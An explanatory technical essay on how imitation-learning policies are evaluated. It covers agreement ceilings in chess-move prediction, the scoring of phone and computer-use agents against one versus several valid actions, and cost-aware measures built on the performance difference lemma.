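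The ceiling depends on what counts as the state. Suppose the player who chooses three moves 60%, 30% and 10% of the time has just moved a knight in half of these cases, and then plays the first move 90% of the time and the second 10%. In the other half, the frequencies are 30%, 50% and 20%. The overall frequencies are still 60%, 30% and 10%, but a policy that can use the previous move as input can predict the first move after a knight move and the second move otherwise. It will match 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of choices, instead of 60%. Extra information can never lower the ceiling, since a policy can ignore it. If the expert has a memory, the state has to include what the expert remembers, so that predictable choices aren't counted as noise.

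### Where the ceiling might be

Any score a policy achieves is a lower bound on the ceiling, apart from sampling error. The ceiling for the blitz test set is therefore at least about 57%, given the inputs Maia-3 receives. An upper bound is harder to find.

Monroe and colleagues suspect that prediction accuracy for weaker players is already near its ceiling, because it seems to level off at around 50%. They think weak play is simple but inconsistent, so most of the uncertainty in predicting it is inherent and a better model could remove little of it. They see strong play as more consistent but harder to work out, which would explain why making the model larger helped several times more with strong players than with weak ones. Their own scores fall above a rating of about 2600, but they leave open whether predictability itself falls there or keeps rising with skill.

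However, a plateau is only weak evidence that agreement can go no higher. Models with the same inputs and similar training data may all stop improving at the same point because they lack the same information. Move history helped most for the weaker players, for whom model size helped least, and in *Otter* the clock added 2 points even for players rated below 1100. The 50% figure is probably the limit for the inputs these models had, and better inputs might raise it.

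Repeated positions would give a more direct estimate. If 1,000 people have faced the same position, the share who played the most popular move is close to the ceiling for that position. With only a few repeats, this method overestimates the ceiling. In the 60-30-10 example, two players choose the same move 46% of the time, giving a top share of 100%, and different moves 54% of the time, giving 50%. The average is 73%, although the true ceiling is 60%. A tester could avoid this by finding the most popular move in half of the games and counting how often people played it in the other half. This tends to underestimate the ceiling, because a small sample sometimes picks the wrong move, so the ceiling should lie between the two estimates.

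Pairs of observations also give bounds on the ceiling. Let A be the probability that two independent choices in the same position are the same. Two observations per position are enough to estimate A without bias. If m is the probability of the most common move, then A is at least m² (the chance that both choices are that move) and at most m. The ceiling, m, therefore lies between A and √A. In the example, A is 0.46, so the ceiling is between 46% and 68%. The same bounds hold for averages over many positions.

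The main obstacle is that most chess positions occur only once. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* collected about 1.2 million positions that had each occurred more than ten times, to predict where many people go wrong. Almost all of them came from the beginning or end of a game. An estimate from such positions may not hold for the middle game, since agreement can vary by phase. *Otter* matched 52.5% of moves in the opening, 55.8% in the middle game and 62.5% in the endgame. The middle-game dip in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* is weaker evidence, because its models receive only the last four moves and not the board, so by then they may lack the information needed to work out the position.

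Pooling repeated positions from different players also mixes ratings, histories and clock times, which makes the estimate of the highest possible agreement too low for a policy that takes these as input. Splitting the data by rating would fix part of this but leave fewer repeats in each group. Middle-game positions rarely repeat, so an estimate there would probably require showing the same positions to many players, who would choose moves without having played the game that led there.

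### Why the most common move can beat the players who chose it

A policy that always picks the most common human move may play better chess than the humans it learned from, as the Maia models seem to do. In the online games reported in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, people played against the Maia model closest to their own rating. Against opponents rated around 1100, the model trained on players rated 1100 to 1199 performed like a player rated 1251. Against opponents rated around 2500, the closest model, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, performed like a player rated 2138. The second figure is less certain because Maia scored only 12.5% against players rated above 2400, and a rating calculated from such one-sided results is unreliable.

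*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen. Suppose ten players face a series of difficult positions. In each one, six find the good move and the other four make four different mistakes, with the mistakes spread evenly among the players over the series. Every player errs in 40% of the positions, but the most common move is always the good one. Picking the most common move works like a majority vote, which removes the errors that people don't share.

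A replica gets no such benefit. If a policy reproduces the average of the players' probabilities, its expected result is the average of their results, which cannot exceed the best player's. To do better, the policy has to shift probability towards the most common moves. Developers usually do this by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that adjusts the probabilities before sampling. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5, the policy squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. Near zero, it almost always plays the most common move.

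To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on games whose players were rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. They rated each model from 300 games against Stockfish at three levels. At a temperature close to zero, the first two models reached about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not surpass its players, which they attribute to a lack of diversity in the data. Voting only removes errors that differ from person to person, so if six players in ten make the same mistake in a position, that mistake is still the most common move.

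Allie's games give a rough measure of the effect in a stronger model. One version imitated a player of the opponent's rating by sampling moves from Allie's predicted probabilities. Another always played the most probable move for a player rated 2500. Against opponents rated about 2500, both versions imitated players of the same level and differed mainly in how they chose moves. The sampling version performed at 2136 and the other at 2260. Both were still far weaker than the players they imitated, so choosing the most probable move made up for only part of what the model had failed to learn. Against opponents rated 1100, the sampling version performed at 1134, closer to the human level than Maia's 1251.

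The same mechanism makes mistakes hard to predict. Tarun Kumar S reports that *Otter* systematically predicts too few blunders, since at any moment a sensible move is usually more likely than a particular bad one. The autopilots in the 1992 flight experiment flew more smoothly than their pilots for a similar reason. Sampling is better for a training partner that should make mistakes like a beginner, even though it matches a smaller share of moves.

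### Predicting one particular player

Players with the same rating still differ. Suppose the 60-30-10 split comes from ten players, six of whom always play the first move, three the second and one the third. A policy given only their rating can match at most 60% of their moves, but a policy also given the player's identity could match all of them. Real players also vary from game to game, so identifying the player will raise agreement by less than this.

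The earlier method of modelling individuals, which needed 5,000 games, adjusted a Maia model directly to one person's play. With only 1,000 games, the adjusted model predicted worse than the original. In 2025, Tang and colleagues built Maia4All to work with only 20 games. They first retrained Maia-2 on players with long records, spread evenly over the skill levels, and gave each player a list of numbers representing their style. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar players in this set and takes a weighted average of their numbers as a starting point. Further training then adjusts only the new player's numbers to fit their moves.

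Tang and colleagues tested the method on 110 players it had not trained on, with 2,048 positions from each. With 20 games per player, it matched 53.2% of moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2 and 51.3% for Maia. The starting point alone matched 51.7%, so most of the gain came from fitting the player's own moves. Skipping the first stage and adjusting Maia-2 directly gave 51.9%. Using 500 games per player instead of 20 raised the method's score only to 53.7%.

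Recognising a chess player from a set of games is much easier than predicting the player's next move, so a gain of only 2 points doesn't mean that players have little individual style. Monroe and colleagues cite a 2021 study by McIlroy-Young and colleagues that reliably identified players from just a few games. The matching network in Maia4All picked the right player from 1,100 candidates 89% of the time, using about 800 positions from 20 games. The candidates were players from its training set, which makes the task easier, but guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. The network also couldn't rely on the first few opening moves, because Tang and colleagues removed the first ten half-moves of every game.

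The two results are compatible because small differences add up. With 20 games per player, Maia4All lowered perplexity on the new players from Maia-2's 4.53 to 4.30, an average gain in log-likelihood of about 0.05 per move. Over 800 moves, the gain adds up to about 42. If the moves were independent, the personal model would therefore assign the full sequence a probability about 10¹⁸ times higher than the general model would. A player's style can be obvious over many games even if it rarely changes which move is most likely.

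The gains from history, the clock and the player's identity cannot be added together, because they come from different models and the three inputs partly carry the same information. A player's recent moves, for example, give some indication of who is playing. Tang and colleagues note that the same person does not always make the same choice in the same position, so even a policy with all three inputs could not reach 100% agreement.

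## When several actions are right: scoring computer-use agents

The agreement ceiling in chess is below 100% because people don't always play the same move in the same position. Programs that operate a phone or computer raise a different problem, which would exist even if the expert always acted the same way. Suppose someone always starts a search in a shopping app by tapping the magnifying glass. A policy could learn this habit and match it every time, so the agreement ceiling on that step is 100%. But tapping the search bar opens the same screen, so an agent that always taps the bar has 0% agreement on that step even though it completes every search.

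Choices can also vary when only one action is right. In a chess position with only one winning move, players may choose among three moves, two of which are mistakes. The expert's probabilities, p(a | s), describe what the expert does, but which actions work depends on the task. A thousand demonstrations by someone with fixed habits would not reveal other actions that work.

### What a mismatch leaves open

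*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the *valid action set*, A*(s), as all the actions that would correctly advance the task from state s. A demonstration supplies only one of these actions. An agent's action that matches it is valid, but one that differs may be either another valid action or a mistake.

Going back is a common example. On many screens, an arrow in the app and the phone's back gesture lead to the same previous page, but only some of the matching rules described earlier treat them as equal. Treating them as equal fixes most of these mismatches, but not all. When the keyboard is open, for instance, the back gesture usually closes it first.

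The share of steps on which an agent acts validly is its step accuracy plus the share on which it chooses some other valid action. A scorer with one reference action per step counts those other valid actions as errors, so two agents with 70% step accuracy could differ widely in how often they act validly. One might choose valid alternatives on 25% of steps and err on 5%, while the other errs on the remaining 30%.

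Deciding which actions count as right takes judgement. Most wrong taps on a phone can be undone, so requiring only that the task remain possible would allow nearly any action. Yang and colleagues require that the action advance the task, but people can disagree about whether a detour through an extra menu does that.

### Scoring along a recorded path

AndroidControl, a dataset of 15,283 demonstrations on Android phones, and Mind2Web, a similar one for websites, are two common sources of test steps. In the usual procedure, as Qu and colleagues describe it, the agent receives the instruction, the recorded screenshot for the current step and a history of the demonstrator's earlier actions. The history and the next screenshot come from the recording even when the agent chooses a different action. Step accuracy is the share of steps where the agent's action exactly matches the demonstrator's.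 *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (October 2026) still scores AndroidControl against a single annotated action per step.

Because the test returns to the recorded path, an agent that deviates once loses credit for only one step. When whole tasks are scored, it loses credit for the entire task, because every step has to match. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake but chooses the demonstrator's action only 90% of the time. If its choices are independent, it will match every step of a ten-step task with probability 0.9¹⁰, so it will get credit for about 35% of such tasks even though it completes all of them.

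*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) works through three small cases. Its main dataset holds the result of every available action on each page of an app, so an agent can leave the demonstrated route and still reach real pages. The paper compares the agent's first action with the demonstrator's first, the agent's second with the demonstrator's second, and so on.

| Task | Difference from the recorded route | Right position | Right text |
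|---|---|---|---|
| Find today's gold price | Typed "Gold Price" instead of "Today's Gold Price" | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Turn on night mode | Opened Settings on the way to Display Mode | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Add a black tea latte to the cart | Searched for "Black tea Latte" instead of "Latte" | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

All three tasks succeed, but none matches the recorded route completely. Step accuracy is 7 out of 10 by position, 6 out of 10 by text, and 5 out of 10 if both must be right. In the night-mode task, the extra tap on Settings puts every later action one step late, so two taps identical to the demonstrator's count as mismatches. Scoring that returned to the recorded screen after each step would probably have penalised only the tap on Settings. The gold-price search counts as a mismatch because its word-level F1 score is exactly 0.8 and the rule requires more than 0.8.

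The same gap appears in the full test of 2,689 tasks, where the agent completed 54.1% but matched the whole recorded route in only 33.5%. Valid alternatives may not explain all of the difference, since a run still counts as successful if it continues after reaching the key page.

*UItron* (2025) likewise reports that the same models consistently scored higher in live apps than on recorded tasks, and attributes this to their freedom to explore and recover from errors. Recovering from an error differs from choosing a valid alternative action, because an agent that opens the wrong menu and comes back has still made a mistake, even though it finishes the task.

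### Accepting several actions at each step

The most direct remedy is to list more of the valid actions. *MobiBench* started from recorded tasks in 66 apps and used two language models to propose every action that could reasonably advance each task. Human annotators then added missing actions and removed wrong ones, and three people checked each step and decided by majority. The final lists averaged 2.95 valid actions per step.

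They tested one GPT-4.1 agent on the same 105 tasks in four ways. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. Long tasks have at least 12 steps, and crowded screens have more than 40 interface elements on average.

| Scoring method | All tasks | Long tasks | Crowded screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded path, one accepted action | 16.2 | 0.0 | 29.2 |
| Recorded path, several accepted actions | 34.0 | 19.5 | 47.9 |
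| Live app, automatic checks | 30.6 | 23.0 | 14.6 |
| Live app, human judges | 32.3 | 24.5 | 17.4 |

Accepting several actions roughly doubled the overall score and brought it close to the human judges' score. *MobiBench* reports 94.72% agreement with human evaluators, but that number appears to compare only the overall success rates (34.0 is about 5.3% higher than 32.3). Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel, and the table suggests that some did. On crowded screens, the multi-action score was nearly three times the human judges' score, although there were only 16 such tasks.

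*MobiBench* explains this by noting that the recorded route is often the shortest. An agent that picks a valid but longer route gets credit for its first step and is then put back on the short route, with a history that shows the demonstrator's action in place of its own. Even single-action scoring gave higher scores than the human judges did on those tasks, so returning the agent to the recorded path can inflate a score by itself. The method also can't test whether an agent would recover from a wrong screen.

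Scoring against a single reference action lowers some agents' scores more than others. With the best set-up for each model, GPT-4.1 completed 42.7% of *MobiBench* tasks and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini completed 32.7%, a gap of 10 points. When scored against one action per step, they reached 27.4% and 23.0%, a gap of 4.4 points. Because the stronger model lost more, adding the same number of points to every old score would not correct them.

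This approach mostly takes human effort. For the 105 tasks, annotators had to visit 991 app pages, compared with an estimated 6,533 if they had recorded every valid route in full. The list of accepted actions may also be most complete for actions that language models tend to propose, since models drafted the first version. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach for desktop computers. Its benchmark, AgentNetBench, uses human demonstrations and gives several accepted actions per step.

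### Merging demonstrations into a graph

Longer lists of actions still restrict the agent to one sequence of screens. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows different sequences. It consists of phone requests collected from older adults. For 119 of these requests, in apps for payment, messaging, maps, shopping and travel, annotators recorded several valid routes on real phones. Software then matched screens across recordings by the app's identity, fixed text and component layout. It merged matching screens into single nodes, linked by the annotators' actions.

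The agent starts at the first node. If its action matches one of the outgoing links, it moves to the next node. It succeeds if it reaches an end node and declares the task finished. Merging can create routes that nobody demonstrated. For example, if one person reaches a product page by searching and another through a menu, and they then add the product to the cart in different ways, the graph contains four complete routes from two recordings.

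The graph's accuracy depends on correctly judging when two screens are the same. Two product pages may look identical even though one customer has already put the item in the cart and the other hasn't. Merging them would let an agent skip a necessary step. A valid action that no annotator took is also still scored as a failure, and it now ends the whole attempt.

No system scored above 31.1% on the graph tasks. The agent GUI-Owl-1.5 completed 20.2% of them, compared with 68.5% of the 130 tasks that Zhan and colleagues ran in live apps. They suggest that the need to match a link may be partly responsible, but warn that the two groups contain different tasks and apps. Measuring the effect of merging would require scoring the same agents on the same tasks against a single demonstration.

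Some testers avoid new annotation by sampling several answers and counting a match if any of them equals the recorded action. This changes which systems score best. On Yang and colleagues' corrected version of AndroidControl, their 8-billion-parameter model led Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 64.3% to 56.5% with one answer, but trailed it by 70.6% to 72.9% with four. Qu and colleagues found a similar reversal when models wrote out their reasoning before acting, which lowered the score with one answer but raised it with eight. Sampling gives some credit to an agent that divides its choices among several valid actions, but it gives the same credit to one that guesses. On a real phone, a wrong first guess may send a message before the agent can try again.

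### When the recorded action is wrong

All of this assumes that the demonstrated action is valid. According to Yang and colleagues, roughly 20% of AndroidControl's steps have errors in the action type or the coordinates. On those steps, an agent can be marked wrong for a correct action or get credit for reproducing the error.

If all of those errors fell outside the matching tolerance, an agent that always acted correctly would score about 80%. Yet in Qu and colleagues' tests, the model UI-TARS-72B-SFT matched 95% of AndroidControl's actions when given an instruction for each step. Either many of the errors are small enough to fall within the tolerance, or models trained on similar data have learned to reproduce them. The second possibility is worse, because a higher score would then partly measure how well a model had learned the errors.

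Yang and colleagues corrected the labels in AndroidControl and in a version of Mind2Web that includes screenshots. They also rewrote Mind2Web's action histories, which were in an unnatural symbolic code. Careful correction tends to keep a test small, and theirs uses 398 AndroidControl steps. Even if those steps were independent, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

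It is hard to say how much the corrections change scores. With single-step instructions, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 93.0% on the original labels in Qu and colleagues' tests but 48.5% on the corrected labels in Yang and colleagues' tests. Correcting 20% of the labels can change a score by at most 20 points on the same steps, so most of the 44.5-point drop must come from other differences between the tests, such as the choice of steps, the prompts or the matching rules.

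To clean their training data automatically, Yang and colleagues had a model predict each step ten times and discarded steps where it matched the label less than 30% of the time. This removes many wrong labels, but also correct actions that the model rarely predicted. Applied to a test set, the same filter would raise scores by deleting the steps on which agents and demonstrators disagree most often.

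Redundant steps also make bad reference actions. Wang and colleagues let their annotators make mistakes so that agents would learn to notice and correct errors. A language model compares the screens before and after each action and flags steps that are wrong or unnecessary, and training skips them. In a test, such steps would lower the score of an agent that took a more direct route, much as the pilots' stray corrections would have lowered the autopilot's score.

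### What strict matching can diagnose

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Act2Intention* that their step score is conservative and counts a system back action as a mismatch when the reference used the in-app button. They keep the score for "fine-grained diagnosis" and also report completed tasks in a live emulator. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) points out that completion alone shows whether an agent finished but not how reliably it worked.

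Step scores can locate a fault that a task score hides. A small model called UI Genie completed only 1.6% of *MobiBench* tasks, but the figure rose to 39.0% when the testers left out the steps that open the app and declare the task finished, so the model could do much of the work in between. The testers used scoring that accepts several actions, but strict scoring could probably have revealed the fault too, because there are few valid ways to declare a task finished.

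Strict matching is a less reliable way to diagnose an agent's weaknesses when many actions are valid. Wu and colleagues' agent got the text right for 84% of clicks, but the direction right for only 55% of scrolls. They point out that agents usually scroll to look for something that isn't on the screen, and there may be more than one reasonable direction to look in. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is worse at scrolling, because strict matching can count reasonable actions as errors, and does so more often for some types of action than for others.

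The same doubt applies to one of Yan and colleagues' results. They gave agents a record of how the user had carried out a similar task, which raised one model's step score from 47.0% to 56.9%. The record may have helped the agent find a working route, or shown it which of several working routes the user prefers. Learning the user's preference is useful for a personal assistant, but it isn't evidence of greater competence.

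A tester can make mismatches more informative by narrowing the instruction. "Buy a textbook" leaves many first actions open, while "tap the search bar" leaves about one. On AndroidControl, which provides both kinds of instruction, Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model matched 88.9% of actions with the narrow kind and 64.3% with the broad kind. Broad instructions require harder planning and also allow more valid actions, and the two scores alone can't show how much each contributes to the difference.

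A reviewer could estimate the share of valid actions by checking a random sample of mismatches by hand. If an agent matches the expert on 70% of steps, and 40% of the sampled mismatches were valid, the estimate is 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 82%. This takes far less work than annotating the whole test, though someone has to repeat it for each new agent.

### Training against one answer

Testing a policy against a single reference action distorts its score, and training against one also changes how the policy acts. In behaviour cloning, any probability the policy gives to another valid action raises the penalty on that step. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is for matching the recorded action, a valid alternative gets the same low reward as a mistake.

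In the version Yang and colleagues use, the policy samples a group of actions for the same state, and training compares each action's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight samples are the demonstrated tap on the in-app arrow, five are the equally valid back gesture and one is a wrong button. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each tap on the arrow gets an *advantage* of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and training makes it more likely. Each of the other six actions gets about −0.6, which makes it less likely. The back gesture receives five-sixths of this total penalty because it accounts for five of the six.

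If training continues until the policy always taps the arrow, its expected agreement in this state rises from 25% to 100%, while its share of valid actions rises only from 87.5% to 100%. Most of the gain in agreement comes from switching from other valid actions to the arrow. The policy also learns to avoid the gesture, which could hurt its performance in an app with no arrow. If none of the eight samples had been an arrow tap, all the rewards would have been equal, and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

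Yang and colleagues' remedy is to shrink the negative advantages, multiplying them by min(λ₀ + κp, 1), where p is the share of the group that matched and λ₀ and κ are settings. They usually make κ positive, so mismatches are discouraged least when few samples match. They reason that once a policy mostly chooses the demonstrated action, its remaining mismatches are more likely to be real errors. With λ₀ = 0.5 and κ = 1, the multiplier in the example is 0.75. It reduces the penalties for the wrong button and the gesture equally, because the method can't tell them apart. Yang and colleagues also report that the results are sensitive to the settings.

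Their results hint at how far training narrows a policy's choices. Sampling four answers instead of one raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the corrected AndroidControl steps by 11.3 points before training, but by only 6.3 points after. Part of this drop is because the trained model started from a higher score and had less room to improve, but four attempts also recovered a smaller share of the first-attempt misses, 18% compared with 25% before training. That share changed much less in two older models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Despite the narrowing, the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on live phone tasks rose from 30.4% to 42.6% over the full course of training.

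## What a disagreement costs

Sorting actions into valid and invalid does not show how much each action affects the outcome. A robot that drives along the rougher side of a corridor arrives slightly later than its expert would, and a robot that misses the turn at the end never arrives, but each adds one mismatch to an agreement count.

### Action values and advantage

Suppose a delivery robot makes 20 decisions on every run. In each of the first 19, it picks a side of the corridor for the next stretch, and taking the rougher side reduces its score by 0.1 points because it loses time. The 20th decision is at a junction, where a left turn leads to the delivery bay and earns 100 points, and a right turn leads to a locked door and earns nothing. The expert always takes the smooth side and turns left, so its return is 100.

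The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expert's expected return from that state onwards. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the robot takes action a now and the expert makes every later decision. The *advantage* of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, define all three for any policy, giving later rewards less weight.

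At the junction, V is 100 and turning right has an action value of 0, so its advantage is −100. In the corridor, the rough side has an action value of 99.9 and an advantage of −0.1. The cost of an action is its advantage with the sign reversed, V(s) − Q(s, a). If the expert is deterministic, its own action has a cost of 0.

### The costs add up to the gap in return

The *performance difference lemma* says that the costs of a policy's actions, added up along its own rollouts, equal the gap in return between the expert and the policy:

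J(expert) − J(policy) = Σₜ E[V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here J is the average return, the sum runs over the decisions in an episode, and E is an average over the learned policy's rollouts. V and Q are still the expert's. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) credits the result to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford.

We can see why the lemma holds by having the learned policy start each run and the expert take over partway. If the expert takes over at the start, the average return is J(expert). Each time the handover moves one decision later, the policy makes one more decision, and the average return falls by the cost of that decision. When the handover reaches the end of the episode, the policy has made every decision and the average return is J(policy). The argument involves no approximation, so the lemma holds however many mistakes the policy makes.

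Here are three policies for the delivery robot:

| | Agreement | Total cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: takes the rough side once, turns left | 95% | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| Y: always takes the smooth side, turns right | 95% | 100 | 0 |
| Z: always takes the rough side, turns left | 5% | 1.9 | 98.1 |

X and Y each match the expert in 19 of 20 states, but X is almost as good as the expert and Y is useless. Z matches the expert only at the junction and still does nearly as well as X. Agreement gives these results because it replaces every cost in the lemma with 0 for a match or 1 for a mismatch. With a deterministic expert, the gap in return is the average number of mismatches per run times the average cost of a mismatch, and agreement measures only the first of these. (With a random expert, V averages over its good and bad choices, so even an action that matches one of its blunders has a cost.)

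Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, construct a task where, of two policies, the one that agrees more with the expert earns less. A program starts in the middle of a row of squares. The expert walks left and, one square before the end, steps down to collect the full reward. One policy always goes left and misses the step down. Another always goes right and collects a reward at that end, less than one point below the full one. With 19 squares on each side of the start, the full reward is 60. On its own run, the first policy matches the expert in 19 of 20 decisions but earns 0, while the second matches in one of 20 and earns more than 59. Most of the second policy's steps lose no reward, because the expert would still have time to turn round, and only the step onto the last square gives up the full reward.

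A disastrous mistake can even make the expert easier to match afterwards. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of learning to drive near a cliff. If the expert would steer straight ahead once the car had gone over the edge, a policy that drives off immediately can agree with the expert almost perfectly. A training method that treats all mismatches alike may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

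The lemma averages over states that the learned policy reaches, while held-out states come from the expert's runs. The delivery robot visits the same 20 states whoever drives, but in most tasks the two sets differ. The next section covers the consequences. Swapping the two policies doesn't avoid the problem. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) states the lemma for any pair of policies, so it can also average over the expert's states. But the action values must then be the learned policy's, and a recording of the expert doesn't show what would have happened if the learned policy had taken over.

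### Measures that include the cost

*Regret* is the value of the best available action minus the value of the chosen one. If the expert is optimal, regret equals the cost in the lemma. If it isn't, an action that is better than the expert's choice has a negative cost, but it still has positive regret if an even better action is available.

Chess analysts have long used a version of this. They take a strong engine's evaluation of the position as the value and measure it in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. *VAM* (2026), which studies a way of training language models on chess, calculates the loss of each move as

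loss = max(0, E_before − E_after)

where both evaluations are Stockfish's, from the player's point of view. The average over a player's moves is the *average centipawn loss*. An engine's evaluation shifts a little from one position to the next even after the best move. Because the formula turns negative losses into zero, those shifts can only add to the average.

A centipawn is also not worth the same everywhere. *Game Intelligence* (2023) names this as the main weakness of such measures, and notes that backgammon engines traditionally work with the probability of winning instead. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which tests chess commentary by language models, converts an evaluation of c centipawns into a winning percentage with a formula that simplifies to

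Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c))

Losing 100 centipawns in a level position lowers the winning percentage from 50 to 40.9. Losing the same amount when ten pawns ahead lowers it by only about one point. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark for language models, follows Lichess and classifies a drop of 10 points as an inaccuracy, 20 as a mistake and 30 as a blunder. A move in a level position therefore has to lose about 377 centipawns to count as a blunder.

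Averages can mislead in other ways. According to *Ailed* (2026), which describes a chess program with simulated emotions, centipawn loss shrinks in the worst positions because little is left to lose, and this looks like better play. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) points out that a player can also lower the average on purpose by prolonging a drawn game with easy moves, and proposes using the total loss over the game, which easy moves don't reduce. A total is also closer to the lemma, where costs add up over the episode.

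Bastani and colleagues put costs into training. They wanted to copy a neural network's policy into a decision tree, because it is far easier to prove that a tree behaves safely. They started from an existing method, DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert labels the states the learner reaches, and the learner then trains on all the labelled states so far. Their own method, VIPER, gives each state a weight:

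w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

VIPER weights each state by how much reward the worst action there would lose. It draws training states in proportion to these weights, so the tree is trained on many examples of states where a mistake could lose a lot of reward.

The same weights can turn agreement into a cost-sensitive score, which divides the total weight of the states where the policy matches the expert by the total weight of all states. For the delivery robot, the junction has a weight of 100 and each of the 19 corridor decisions has a weight of 0.1. Policy X then scores 99.9%, Y scores 1.9% and Z scores 98.1%, much like their returns. The score is less accurate when there are more than two actions, because it treats every mismatch in a state as the worst one possible there. If a third exit from the junction also led to the delivery bay, taking it would count as heavily as driving to the locked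 door.

On a version of the Atari game Pong in which the tree received positions and speeds instead of images, the smallest tree that played perfectly had 769 nodes when trained with VIPER and 7,967 when trained with DAgger, which counted all mismatches equally. Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's tree was probably smaller because VIPER concentrates on critical states.

Later results are less favourable. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) found no benefit from VIPER's weighted sampling over DAgger in its own comparisons and cites another study that found the same. It also reports that VIPER's perfect score at balancing a pole on a cart came from an easier version of the task, with 200 steps instead of 500. On the 500-step version, another group measured an average of 367. The lemma shows that costs matter for judging a policy,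 but not that weighting the training data by cost will always produce a better one.

### Equally good policies that disagree

If many actions don't reduce the return, two policies can disagree often and still earn the same return. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence of how often this happens. They studied two programs, DoubleDQN and R2D2, that learn Atari games by estimating action values and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. After every learning update, they measured the share of states in which that top action had changed.

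On average, a single update changed the top action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change 10% of a policy's choices, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, each update still changed the top action in about 5% of states, although scores had levelled off. In Pong, the policy was arguably already optimal by then.

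Suppose a tester picks one of these late versions as the expert. The version one update later plays about as well but agrees with it in only about 95% of states. A student that also scores 95% matches the expert as closely as that next version does, so the remaining 5% is little evidence of the student's quality. When the expert is a trained network, it would be useful to report how well neighbouring versions agree with each other. This figure would serve much the same purpose as the agreement ceiling does for variable human players.

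Schaul and colleagues call the policies that have the same value in every state a *null space*. For example, moving up and then left may lead to the same place as moving left and then up, and a player's button presses may have no effect during a fall. In Catch, a simple game of moving a paddle under a falling ball, they could calculate the true action values. Late in training, the changes occurred mostly in states where the best actions were tied, often with the ball still high above the paddle.

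The Atari results are harder to interpret. Most of the changes were not between actions known to have the same effect, and when the researchers gave the program three copies of every action, it did not switch mainly between copies. An algorithm that widened the gap between the best and second-best action values substantially reduced the changes, which suggests that many were between actions with similar estimates. But some of the changes may still have been mistakes, because a steady score shows only that their effects on the score were small or cancelled out.

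Viano and colleagues show that a program can catch up with an expert's return without behaving more like the expert. They compared DAgger with their own method, OVI, which learns action values from the expert's choices and is designed only to match the expert's return. In an artificial task with a huge number of optimal policies, OVI closed the gap in return much faster than DAgger. Yet the statistical distance between OVI's runs and the expert's stayed constant, while DAgger's runs grew steadily more similar to the expert's. DAgger used its data to learn which of many equally good policies the expert followed, which would be useful if the aim were to predict the expert.

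### When the mismatch is the better move

In the cases so far, the expert has been at least as good as the policy. If the policy finds a better action than the expert's, the cost in the lemma is negative and the action raises the policy's return above the expert's, but it still counts as an error in the agreement measure.

The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared it with a network of the same design trained to predict human moves. On a set of professional games, the human-trained network's first choice matched 54.3% of moves, while the self-play network matched 49.0% after three days of training. But the self-play program began beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours. After the three days, it won 100 games to 0 against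 AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Silver and colleagues suggest that the self-play program may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

The human-trained network had learned from amateur games, on which it matched 60.4% of moves, so a network trained on professional games might have widened the gap. The percentages also describe each network's first choice, while the players that won these games searched ahead. A larger self-play network, trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice and 5,185 with search. The published figures don't show how often the full program would have chosen the professional's move.

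The larger network also matched more professional moves than the smaller one, 51.3% compared with 49.0%, so stronger programs didn't always play less like humans. Some of the self-play program's departures from human moves were presumably improvements and others were mistakes that longer training removed, but a match count can't distinguish between them. In another test, Silver and colleagues merged the network that chose moves with the one that judged positions. The merged network predicted professional moves slightly less well, but the program that used it gained about 600 Elo points, enough to win about 97% of games against the version with separate networks.

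Measures based on an engine's evaluation have a similar limitation. If a chess program became stronger than the engine that scores it, the engine would score some of the program's best moves as losses.

### Where the action values come from

All these measures need action values, and recordings of human experts don't include them. Chess has engines that can evaluate any position, and a network trained by reinforcement learning often estimates action values anyway. When the expert is a person using a phone or driving a car, someone has to measure or guess the action values.

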